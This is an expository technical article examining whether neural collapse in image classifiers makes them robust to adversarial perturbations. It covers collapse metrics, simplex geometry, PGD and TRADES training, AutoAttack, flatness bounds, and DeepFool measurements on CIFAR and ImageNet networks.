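# Neural collapse and adversarial robustness: what attacks do to collapsed features, and how adversarially trained networks collapse

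## Neural collapse, adversarial attacks and adversarial training

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern that appears in neural-network classifiers late in training. A classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, called its feature vector, and a final linear layer assigns a class to that vector. If training continues long after the network has fitted every training image, the feature vectors of each class gather at a single point. The points for the different classes form a simplex, a symmetric arrangement in which all classes are equally far apart, and as far apart as such an arrangement allows. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, named the pattern and measured it in three network architectures on seven image datasets.

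Ordinary image classifiers undergo neural collapse, which places their classes as far apart as possible in feature space, but they still misclassify images after changes that people can hardly see. This seems surprising, because making a network take a picture of a cat for a dog requires moving the picture's feature vector across a wide gap. Whether the geometry protects a network at all depends a good deal on what one measures, both in the features and in the attacks.

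### Features, class means and the terminal phase

Papyan and colleagues treat a network as two parts. The layers before the last compute a function $h$ that maps an image $x$ to its feature $h(x)$, a vector of $p$ numbers. The last layer has a weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$ for each of the $C$ classes. It gives class $c$ the score $\langle w_c, h(x)\rangle + b_c$, called a logit, and the network outputs the class with the largest logit.

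Take a training set with $N$ images in each class, and write $h_{i,c}$ for the feature of the $i$-th image of class $c$. The average feature of class $c$ is $\mu_c$, and the average over all images is $\mu_G$. The vector $\mu_c - \mu_G$ points from the common center to class $c$, and "class mean" usually denotes this centered vector. Two covariance matrices describe the layout of the features:

$$\Sigma_B = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c (\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_W = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{i,c} (h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top.$$

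The between-class covariance $\Sigma_B$ measures how far the classes lie from the common center, and the within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ how far the images of a class scatter around their mean.

Neural collapse occurs during the terminal phase of training, which begins at the epoch (one pass through the training set) when the training error first reaches zero. The cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class, is still above zero at that point, and gradient descent keeps lowering it. Because several of the datasets contain mislabeled images, Papyan and colleagues treat the phase as starting at 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% for ImageNet. They trained for 300 to 350 epochs in total.

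### The four properties and how to measure them

NC1, variability collapse, is the shrinking of each class to its mean, so that $\Sigma_W \to 0$. The raw size of $\Sigma_W$ says little, since a network could simply shrink all its features together. The usual metric therefore compares the scatter within classes to the spread between them:

$$\mathrm{NC1} = \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\,\Sigma_W\right).$$

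The dagger denotes the pseudo-inverse, which is used because $\Sigma_B$ has rank at most $C-1$ and the feature space usually has many more dimensions. The result is a noise-to-signal ratio that equals zero when collapse is complete. Much of the evidence on attacked networks comes from *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Papyan and colleagues divide the ratio by $C$ but this paper does not, so its value for the same network is ten times as large on a ten-class dataset.

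NC2 is the convergence of the class means to a simplex. It has two halves, equal lengths and equal, maximally wide angles, and each half has its own metric:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Std}_c\,\|\mu_c-\mu_G\|}{\mathrm{Avg}_c\,\|\mu_c-\mu_G\|} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Avg}_{c\neq c'}\left|\cos(\mu_c-\mu_G,\ \mu_{c'}-\mu_G)+\frac{1}{C-1}\right|.$$

Both metrics go to zero under collapse. Su and colleagues define the length metric as the standard deviation, without the denominator. One metric can be zero when the other is not, since a set of vectors may have the expected angles but different lengths.

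NC3, self-duality, is the alignment of the classifier's weights with the class means, up to a common scale. Let $W$ be the matrix with the weight vectors $w_c$ as rows and $M$ the matrix with the centered class means as columns. The metric is

$$\left\|\frac{W^\top}{\|W\|_F}-\frac{M}{\|M\|_F}\right\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Su and colleagues instead scale each weight vector and each class mean to length one, and take the root of the summed squared differences.

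NC4 concerns decisions. The nearest-class-center rule assigns an input to the class whose training mean, this time uncentered, is closest to its feature. Under NC4 the network's own decisions come to agree with that rule:

$$\arg\max_c\ \langle w_c,h\rangle+b_c \;=\; \arg\min_c\ \|h-\mu_c\|.$$

The metric is the share of images on which the two sides disagree. NC4 follows from the other properties, provided the biases amount to measuring features from $\mu_G$. By NC3 the network then picks the class with the largest $\langle \mu_c-\mu_G,\,h-\mu_G\rangle$. The squared distance to a class mean expands as

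$$\|h-\mu_c\|^2=\|h-\mu_G\|^2-2\langle \mu_c-\mu_G,\,h-\mu_G\rangle+\|\mu_c-\mu_G\|^2.$$

The first term is the same for every class, and the last term is too, by NC2. The class with the largest inner product therefore has the smallest distance.

When Su and colleagues compute NC1 to NC4 on perturbed images, they recompute the class means from the perturbed features. A high NC1 therefore means that the attacked images of a class have scattered around their own new mean. NC1 would not register an attack that merely shifted a whole class to another place.

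### The simplex

The full name of the figure is the simplex equiangular tight frame. Up to rotation and scale, its vectors are the columns of

$$M^\star=\sqrt{\frac{C}{C-1}}\left(I-\frac{1}{C}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top\right),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\mathbf{1}$ a column of ones. For $C=3$ the first column is $\sqrt{3/2}\,\left(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13\right)\approx(0.82,-0.41,-0.41)$, and the other two hold the same numbers in a different order. Each column has length one, and any two have inner product $-\tfrac12$, which is an angle of 120 degrees. The three sum to zero, so they lie in a plane and mark the corners of an equilateral triangle. Four classes give a regular tetrahedron.

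No arrangement with equal angles can do better. Suppose $C$ unit vectors $v_c$ all have the same pairwise cosine $\rho$. The squared length of their sum cannot be negative, so

$$0\le\Big\|\sum_c v_c\Big\|^2=C+C(C-1)\rho,$$

and hence $\rho\ge-1/(C-1)$. The simplex reaches this bound. For ten classes the cosine is $-1/9$ and the angle 96.4 degrees. For a hundred classes they are $-1/99$ and 90.6 degrees, so with many classes the widest equal separation is barely more than a right angle.

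The simplex also helps in interpreting NC1 values. If the class means have length $r$ and the features scatter with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, then $\mathrm{NC1}=(C-1)^2\sigma^2/r^2$ (without the division by $C$). With ten classes, two class means lie about $1.49r$ apart, so the boundary between them is about $0.75r$ from each. Even an NC1 of 1 then means $\sigma=r/9$, which puts the boundary more than six standard deviations from each mean, so random scatter in the features will almost never carry an image across it.

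All this room is in feature space, but an attacker changes pixels. NC1 to NC4 don't limit how far a small change in the pixels can move a feature.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an input $x$, chosen so that the network misclassifies $x+\delta$. "Small" means $\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$ for some norm and radius $\varepsilon$. For an image, the $\ell_\infty$ norm of $\delta$ is the largest absolute change to any pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of $\delta$.

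Most experiments on collapse and robustness use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 60,000 color photographs each, 32 by 32 pixels in size, with 10 and 100 classes. Image files store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image by up to 8 on the original scale, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. The usual $\ell_2$ radius is about 0.5 (Su and colleagues use 128/255), which lets the attacker change one value by half its range, for instance, or all 3,072 by a little over 2 each on the original scale. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, fixes the radii for both datasets at 8/255 and 0.5. Croce and colleagues note that researchers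 choose such thresholds so that the image's true label should stay the same.

The standard way to find a perturbation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as both an attack and a training tool. The attacker computes how the loss $L$ changes with each pixel value, moves every value a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats:

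$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\left(x^k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x^k),y)\right).$$

Here $f$ is the network, $y$ the true label, and $\Pi$ the projection back into the allowed region. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm, if a value has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, the projection resets it to the nearest permitted value. Su and colleagues take ten steps of 2/255 at a radius of 8/255. Without the projection, these steps could move a value by up to 20/255, well outside the radius.

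This attack is untargeted: any wrong class will do. A targeted attack picks a wrong class $y_t$ in advance and lowers the loss for that class:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\left(x^k-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x^k),y_t)\right).$$

An attack can succeed with a single large gradient step. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and applying one step of size 0.3 to the images cut that to 6.4%.

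### Training against attacks

Standard training lowers the average loss on unmodified examples. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, lowers the average of the worst loss within the allowed radius:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters. The inner maximization is an attack, and PGD solves it approximately. The outer minimization is ordinary gradient descent on the attacked images. In practice the two alternate: for each batch the algorithm runs PGD against the network as it currently stands, then updates the network on the perturbed images alone. The price is lower accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' network reached 87.3% on unmodified images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at radius 8/255, while the same architecture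 reached 95.2% on unmodified images after standard training.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed an alternative called TRADES that makes this price adjustable. They split the error under attack into the natural error, on images the network gets wrong anyway, and the boundary error, on images it gets right but which lie within $\varepsilon$ of a decision boundary. The loss has a term for each:

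$$L_{CE}(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{\|\tilde x-x\|\le\varepsilon}L_{KL}(f(x),f(\tilde x)).$$

The cross-entropy term penalizes wrong answers on clean images. The other term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes differences between the predicted probabilities for the clean image $x$ and the perturbed image $\tilde x$. The weight $\beta$ balances the two terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. Su and colleagues use $\beta=6$, a common setting.

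Adversarial training trains the network to assign each perturbed image to its correct class. TRADES uses the label only for the clean image and penalizes differences between the predictions for the clean and perturbed images, even when the clean prediction is wrong. Neither objective includes a term for how the features are arranged, so any simplex that forms in a robust network is a by-product, as it is in standard training.

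### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the radius. Croce and Andriushchenko's team points out that computing it exactly is infeasible for networks of any substantial size, so researchers run an attack and report the share of inputs that are still classified correctly. That figure is only an upper bound, since a better attack might cause more errors. If PGD drives accuracy to zero, the network is therefore not robust at that radius, but if PGD fails, either the network is robust or the attack was too weak.

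A common reason for such a failure is gradient masking, in which the network's gradients mislead the attack although nearby errors exist. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show how easily it arises. Let $z_i$ be the logits and $p_i$ the predicted probabilities. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\nabla_x z_i.$$

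When the network is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and all the other probabilities are close to 0, so the gradient is close to zero. On a computer it can round to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defense in which nearly every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradient without changing the network's decisions, and PGD then gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. The problem is relevant to neural collapse because a long terminal phase of training pushes $p_y$ toward 1 on the training images.

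Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries changes and observes the output. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and the drop was more than 10% for 13 models. It became the standard test on RobustBench and, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), still is. However, AutoAttack can also miss adversarial examples. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a later attack that did better on 16 of 20 defenses, as well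 as work showing that TRADES can mask gradients under some settings.

Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test. A new kind of defense also needs testing with an adaptive attack, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines as one built after the defense is fully specified and with full knowledge of it. Adaptive attacks are hard to design well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defenses whose creators had already tried adaptive attacks, and concluded that designing these attacks can't be automated.

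### The claim of 2020

Papyan and colleagues claimed that the simplex geometry makes networks more robust to adversarial attack. They supported this with an argument about how a simplex responds to noise, and with measurements in which fooling a network took larger perturbations as the terminal phase of training went on.

Several kinds of evidence can test how neural collapse relates to adversarial robustness, and each answers a different question. Theory can show whether a property of the last layer constrains how the network responds to changes in the pixels. Measurements during ordinary training can show whether robustness rises along with collapse, but not whether collapse is the cause, because many other things change over those epochs too. Attacks on fully collapsed networks test whether collapse is enough for robustness, and a successful attack, even with plain PGD, shows that it is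 not. Comparisons of robust training methods test whether collapse is necessary, since one robust network without a simplex would show that it is not. The closest thing to a controlled experiment is to build the simplex into a network by design and compare it with an otherwise identical network that lacks it. Any robustness gain in that comparison is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it, because changing the last layer or the loss can also mask gradients.

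## What theory says about the robustness of a simplex

Papyan and colleagues proved that a simplex is the best arrangement of class means when random noise disturbs the features, and they argued that it resists noise because its singular values are equal. They concluded that collapse brings "stability against random noise and against adversarial noise". The mathematics is sound, but it concerns only the last layer, and a change to the pixels passes through all the earlier layers first.

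### The best arrangement against random noise

Theorem 5 of their paper concerns an ideal designer who may choose any class means of length at most 1 and any linear classifier. Each observation comes from a random class $c$ and equals the mean of that class plus Gaussian noise:

$$h=\mu_c+z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The designer wants to recover $c$ from $h$ with as few errors as possible. Papyan and colleagues compare this to a problem in information theory, where a transmitter sends codewords over a noisy channel and has limited signal strength. For small $\sigma$ the error probability behaves roughly like $e^{-\beta/\sigma^2}$, where

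$$\beta=-\lim_{\sigma\to0}\sigma^2\log P_\sigma(\text{error})$$

is the error exponent. A larger $\beta$ means fewer errors.

When there are only two classes, with means a distance $2d$ apart, only the part of the noise that points from one mean toward the other can cause a confusion. This part is a Gaussian variable with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best boundary runs halfway between the means, so an error occurs only when this variable exceeds $d$. The probability of that falls like $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$ as $\sigma$ shrinks, which gives an exponent of $d^2/2$. With more than two classes, the closest pair of means determines the exponent, because errors between that pair dominate at small $\sigma$.

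The designer therefore has to push the closest pair as far apart as possible. Two unit vectors with cosine $\rho$ lie $\sqrt{2-2\rho}$ apart. The argument that keeps equal cosines from falling below $-1/(C-1)$ works for unequal ones too: among $C$ unit vectors, the largest cosine is at least $-1/(C-1)$. The closest pair is then at most $\sqrt{2C/(C-1)}$ apart, and half of this distance gives the best exponent:

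$$d=\frac12\sqrt{\frac{2C}{C-1}},\qquad \beta^\star=\frac{d^2}{2}=\frac{C}{4(C-1)}.$$

A simplex is the only arrangement that reaches this value, since the closest pair can be this far apart only if every pair has cosine exactly $-1/(C-1)$. Shortening some of the class means doesn't help, because one can always shift and enlarge such an arrangement until all its points lie on the unit sphere, which increases every distance.

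For ten classes, the simplex's exponent is 0.278, which is 11% larger than the 0.25 that class means at right angles would give. For a hundred classes, the advantage is 1%. Such differences can still matter when the noise is weak. At $\sigma=0.1$ and ten classes, the larger exponent makes errors about 16 times rarer.

### Equal singular values

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal directions. If the nonzero singular values of $M$ differ widely, then solving the linear system $y=Mx$ can turn a little noise in $y$ into a lot of noise in $x$. This does not happen if they are all equal. For the simplex,

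$$M^{\star\top}M^\star=\frac{C}{C-1}\left(I-\frac1C\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\right).$$

The matrix in brackets sends constant vectors to zero and leaves vectors whose entries sum to zero unchanged. $M^\star$ therefore has $C-1$ singular values equal to $\sqrt{C/(C-1)}$ and one equal to zero. Under NC3 the classifier weights have the same form. Feature shifts of equal length within the span of the class means then change the logit vector by equal amounts, so the last layer has no especially sensitive direction for an attacker to exploit.

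Papyan and colleagues connected this with earlier proposals to stabilize networks by keeping their weight matrices close to orthogonal. In *Parseval Networks* (2017), for example, Cisse and co-workers forced linear and convolutional layers to be approximate tight frames, which have nearly equal singular values, and found better robustness to adversarial examples. That method constrains layers throughout the network. The stretching factors of successive layers multiply, so if no layer stretches its input, neither does the whole network, but collapse controls only the final factor. Papyan and colleagues claim an implicit stability "in the last-layer" and then say they expected the whole trained network to become more robust, which requires a further premise about the earlier layers.

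### From features to pixels

Unlike random noise, an attacker can choose the direction of the change. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, represents each image as a vector of 512 features. If the class means have length 1, Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.1$ typically moves this vector by about 2.3. With ten classes, the boundary between any two is 0.745 from each of their means, but the noise almost never causes an error because only its component toward another class can move the vector across the boundary. An attacker who could push the vector directly from its class mean toward another would need to move it by only 0.745.

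Even so, the simplex would be the best defense against such an attacker, because it maximizes the smallest distance from a class mean to a boundary. The more serious problem is that real attackers change the input, which does not appear in Theorem 5.

Let $L$ now be a bound on how fast the features move with the input, so that

$$\|h(x+\delta)-h(x)\|_2\le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

for every image and perturbation. If an image's feature lies at its class mean, at distance $d$ from the nearest boundary, then no perturbation shorter than $d/L$ can change the decision. For ten classes and class means of length 1, $d$ is about 0.745. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 8/255 that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by the full amount has an $\ell_2$ length of $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx1.74$. To guarantee safety at this radius, $L$ would have to be below $0.745/1.74\approx0.43$. At the usual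 $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, it would have to be below 1.49.

The ratio $d/L$ is only a guaranteed minimum, so a network with a larger $L$ may still be robust if its features move fastest in directions that lead to no boundary. Without an upper limit on $L$ there is no guarantee, and collapse does not provide one, because it determines the features of the training images but not of the images between them. Collapse does imply a lower limit, since two training images from different classes have features 1.49 apart, and $L$ must therefore be at least 1.49 divided by the distance between the images.

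A network with one input number $x$ and two training examples shows this. Let $x=-1$ belong to class A and $x=1$ to class B. The simplex for two classes consists of the features $-1$ and $1$, with the boundary at 0. The function $h(x)=x$ puts both examples on their vertices. So does a function that stays at $-1$ until $x=0.97$, climbs steeply to $1$ at $x=0.99$ and stays there. Both functions show complete collapse and have $d=1$. With $h(x)=x$, $L$ is 1 and the example at $x=1$ keeps its class until it has moved by 1. With the steep function, $L$ is 100 and a move of 0.02 takes the same example to the boundary.

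Spreading the class means further apart does not help. If a network multiplies all its features by 10, $d$ grows tenfold, but so does $L$, and $d/L$ stays the same. NC1 does not change either, because it is also a ratio. But in Theorem 5 the noise stays the same size when the features grow, so multiplying them by 10 would multiply the exponent by 100. This is why the theorem needs a cap on the length of the class means.

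For a given $L$ and class means of given lengths, the simplex gives the largest $d$, but with ten classes this is only about 5% larger than if the class means were at right angles. Two networks could differ in $L$ by far more than 5%.

### A model without inputs

The standard theory of why networks collapse gives no information about $L$ because it leaves out the input. It is based on the unconstrained features model. Su and colleagues credit this model to Mixon, Parshall and Pi, and Fang and co-workers proposed it independently as the layer-peeled model. In a real network, all features come from one function $h$ with shared parameters. The model instead treats the feature of each training image as a separate vector that the optimizer can place anywhere. The justification is that large networks are flexible enough to produce almost any set of features for a finite training set.

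Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, study the version closest to ordinary training. With $H$ for the matrix of all features, the problem is

$$\min_{W,H,b}\ \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{i,c}\ell_{CE}(Wh_{i,c}+b,\,c)+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\|W\|_F^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\|H\|_F^2+\frac{\lambda_b}{2}\|b\|_2^2,$$

where $\ell_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss and the other terms penalize large weights, features and biases. They proved that if the classes are of equal size and there are at least as many features as classes, every global minimum is a collapsed simplex: all features of a class coincide, and the weight vectors align with them. With more features than classes, there are also no other local minima in which training could get stuck. At every other point where the gradient vanishes, the loss curves downward in some direction, so gradient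 descent from a random start almost surely ends at a simplex.

To test whether the input matters so little, Zhu and colleagues replaced the labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones. Networks that were wide enough memorized the random labels and still collapsed. This supports the model, but it also makes collapse weak evidence of robustness. A network trained on random labels places two similar photographs of a cat, if their labels differ, as far apart in feature space as an ordinary network places a cat and a truck. The two networks have the same last-layer geometry, although the functions that produce it must be very different.

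Another of their experiments suggests the same caution. They trained ResNet-18 with three optimization algorithms, and all three led to collapse, but accuracy on test images differed notably. They explain that infinitely many networks can share the same collapsed features on a training set and differ everywhere else. An attacked image is also outside the training set, so the same explanation applies to robustness.

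The model cannot represent an attack because its objective does not contain the image $x$. It has a list of $NC$ features, one per training image, and no function to evaluate at $x+\delta$. If we added a free feature for each attacked image and gave it the correct label, the optimizer would place that feature on its class mean, however large the perturbation. Nothing in the model requires similar images to have similar features, and $L$ measures that relation.

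Zhu and colleagues recognized that the connection to robustness was unsettled and proposed extending their framework to the features that adversarial training produces. They also cited work in which features that preserve more of the data's structure are more robust to wrong labels than collapsed features are. Su and colleagues also asked for a theoretical analysis, but suggested that it may have to go beyond the unconstrained features model, which does not seem able to deal with perturbed data because of how it is constructed. Their doubt seems justified, since the model does not relate $x$ to $x+\delta$, and that relation would have to come from outside it.

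### Flatness as a route back to the input

One attempt to recover this relation uses the flatness of the loss, meaning how little the loss changes when the network's weights change. At first sight, this has nothing to do with changes to an image. But the first layer of a network multiplies the input by a weight matrix $W_1$, and

$$W_1(x+\delta)=(W_1+\Delta)\,x,\qquad \Delta=\frac{W_1\delta x^\top}{\|x\|_2^2}.$$

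Perturbing the image has the same effect as perturbing the first-layer weights. If small changes to the weights barely change the network's output, small changes to the image can't change it much either.

Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, turned this idea into bounds, building on earlier work by Ma and Ying. They measure sharpness, the opposite of flatness, by $S$, the trace of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. For a network with outputs $f(x)$ and $n$ training images they proved

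$$\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|_2\ \le\ \|W_1\|_2\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\frac{1}{\|x_i\|_2^2}}\ \sqrt S.$$

The left side is the average of the largest rate at which the output changes as the image changes. A similar inequality covers the last-layer features:

$$\|\nabla_x h(x)\|_F\ \le\ \frac{\|W_1\|_2}{\sigma_{\min}(W)\,\|x\|_2}\ \|\nabla_{W_1}f(x)\|_F.$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest factor by which the last layer stretches a feature vector, and the final term measures how strongly the output changes with the first-layer weights. Flatness keeps that term small on average, so the inequality limits how fast features change near a training image. This is a local version of the missing limit on $L$.

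The conditions are restrictive. The link to flatness assumes a squared-error loss and a training loss close to zero, whereas most experiments on collapse use cross-entropy. The bounds also depend on the size of the weights, so a flatter network with larger weights may have a weaker guarantee. The inequality for features gives no useful bound when there are more features than classes, because some feature directions then do not affect the last layer's output and $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is zero. ResNet-18, for example, has 512 features for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. When the weight vectors form a complete simplex, they sum to zero, so $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is zero even with as many features as classes. In that case, the inequality can apply only if there are exactly $C-1$ features.

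This last problem does limited damage, because movements that the last layer ignores cannot change a decision, and the bound on the outputs still holds. A greater limitation is that both bounds are local. They describe the slope at a training image, but an attack may move the image some distance from that point. The steep function in the example above has slope zero at both training points, yet the boundary is only 0.02 from one of them.

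Chen and colleagues trained VGG-11, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and found that higher learning rates led to flatter solutions and less sensitive outputs. So flatness and local stability tend to go together in practice, but the researchers left open how either relates to the simplex geometry.

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, supplied a link from the other side, by proving that collapse makes the loss flat. They use relative flatness, which corrects for the size of the last layer's weights. Its simplified form for a single image and cross-entropy loss shows where the effect comes from:

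$$\kappa=\|W\|_F^2\,\|h(x)\|_2^2\,\sum_j p_j(1-p_j).$$

The $p_j$ are the predicted probabilities, and a small $\kappa$ means a flat loss. When the network is almost certain of one class, every term $p_j(1-p_j)$ is close to zero, and so is $\kappa$.

Suppose that collapse is complete, the class means have length $r$ from their common center, and the weight vectors are $w_c=\lambda(\mu_c-\mu_G)$. Under a mild condition on the position of the center, Han and colleagues showed that for large $\lambda$

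$$\kappa\ \lesssim\ \lambda^2C^3r^4\,e^{-\lambda r^2C/(C-1)}.$$

The scale $\lambda$ can keep growing after the simplex has formed, because larger weights raise the network's confidence and lower the training loss. The exponential then drives $\kappa$ to zero. With ten classes and $r=1$, doubling $\lambda$ from 10 to 20 lowers the bound from about 1.5 to 0.00009.

But doubling all the weights and biases of the last layer doubles every logit without changing the decision on any image, clean or attacked. The flatness that collapse guarantees therefore comes from confidence and needs no change in $d$ or $L$. Chen and colleagues similarly warn that, with cross-entropy, large weights combined with a low loss can make a solution look deceptively flat.

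Han and colleagues studied accuracy on new images, not adversarial robustness. They also found that flatness does not require collapse. When they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a penalty against tight clusters, the clusters stayed loose, but accuracy and relative flatness were about the same as without the penalty.

### Flat loss and adversarial examples

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, compared adversarially trained networks and found that those with a flatter robust loss, which is the loss on attacked images, tended to be more robust on test images. However, the result of Han and colleagues concerns the loss on clean training images, which can be flat even if the network was never trained against any attack. The finding of Stutz and colleagues is also a correlation among networks that had all undergone adversarial training.

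Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, addressed the clean loss directly. Let $m$ be a lower limit on the length of the features and $p$ their number. For a network at a minimum of the loss, they proved that a perturbation $\delta$ raises the loss by at most

$$\frac{L^2\|\delta\|_2^2}{2m^2}\,\kappa\ +\ \frac{Cp\,L^6\|\delta\|_2^3}{24\,m^3}.$$

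A flatter loss shrinks the first term but leaves the second as it is. If $\kappa$ falls all the way to zero and one tolerates a rise in the loss of $\tau$, the guaranteed radius is

$$\|\delta\|_2\le\frac{m}{L^2}\left(\frac{24\,\tau}{Cp}\right)^{1/3}.$$

So even a perfectly flat loss gives only a limited guarantee, and the radius of that guarantee again depends on how fast the features change with the input. The bound shows that flatness cannot replace a limit on $L$, though Walter and colleagues do not present it as tight enough for practical use.

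Their experiments agree. They multiplied the last-layer weights of a trained ResNet-18 by factors from 0.25 to 50, which changes the flatness without retraining, and tracked the loss along the path of a weak attack with an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.025. At large factors, the loss stayed almost constant for much of the path and then rose sharply. The flat region around an image was wider in flatter networks, but not wide enough to keep the label from changing.

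They also tracked sharpness during a standard PGD attack with radius 8/255. It rose to a peak near the decision boundary, where the network is least certain, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept growing. The attacked images ended up in very flat regions where the network was confident but wrong. This happens because the formula for $\kappa$ contains the predicted probabilities but not the true label, so a feature near the wrong vertex of a simplex has as low a sharpness as one near the right vertex.

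## Robustness measured as ordinary training proceeds

The main experimental support for the 2020 claim comes from attacks that Papyan and colleagues ran on their networks at various points during training. The perturbations needed to fool a network grew during the terminal phase, but they could have grown for reasons other than collapse. The attack can also greatly overestimate an image's distance from a decision boundary.

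### The DeepFool measurements

The experiment covered all 21 pairs of architecture and dataset. For each pair, Papyan and colleagues drew 100 test images and looked for the smallest perturbation $r(x)$ that changes the network's answer on an image $x$. Their robustness score is the average size of this perturbation relative to the image:

$$\rho=\mathrm{Avg}_i\,\frac{\|r(x_i)\|_2}{\|x_i\|_2}.$$

They searched with DeepFool, an attack that has no fixed radius. DeepFool approximates the network by a linear function around the current point, which turns the decision boundaries into flat surfaces, and moves the image to the nearest one. It repeats this until the label changes. With two classes, let $f(x)$ be the difference between the two logits. Each step is then

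$$-\frac{f(x)}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2^2}\,\nabla f(x),$$

which has length $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$. In practice, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the attacker also pushes the image slightly past the boundary, for instance by making the perturbation 2% longer.

Multiplying all the logits by 10 multiplies both $f$ and its gradient by 10, so DeepFool's step does not change. High confidence alone therefore does not distort DeepFool's result, though it can leave PGD without a usable gradient.

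Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, the score rose by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452 across the 21 pairs. Most of the improvement in robustness during training came in this phase.

The mean gain is almost ten times the median, so a minority of networks account for most of the total. The 21 gains add up to about 5.15. The eleven at or below the median contribute at most 0.28, so the other ten must average at least 0.49. The fooling perturbation therefore grew by at most 2.5% of the image's length in eleven networks and by an average of about half the image's length in the other ten.

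The score for a single network is also an average, and outliers can dominate it. One image in 100 with a perturbation 2.5 times its own length adds as much to the score as the median gain. The score also includes images the network misclassifies without any attack, because $r(x)$ only has to change the predicted class, correct or not. The VGG network for ImageNet ended training with 50.1% test accuracy, so about half of its test images would count as failures in a measurement of robust accuracy, but here they raise the score.

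### Squared error and faster collapse

Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022), in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, repeated the measurements on networks trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy. This loss is the squared distance between the logits and a target vector with a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. They used the same three architectures on five datasets with ten classes each, leaving out CIFAR-100 and ImageNet because squared error needs extra scaling when there are many classes.

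These networks collapsed too, and their features tended to gather around the class means faster than under cross-entropy. Robustness again rose after the training error reached zero, and it tended to be better than with cross-entropy, "sometimes several magnitudes better".

| | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset–network pairs | 21 | 15 |
| Median gain in the score | 0.0252 | 0.1762 |
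| Mean gain in the score | 0.2452 | 0.9278 |
| Lowest possible average gain among pairs above the median | 0.49 | 1.79 |

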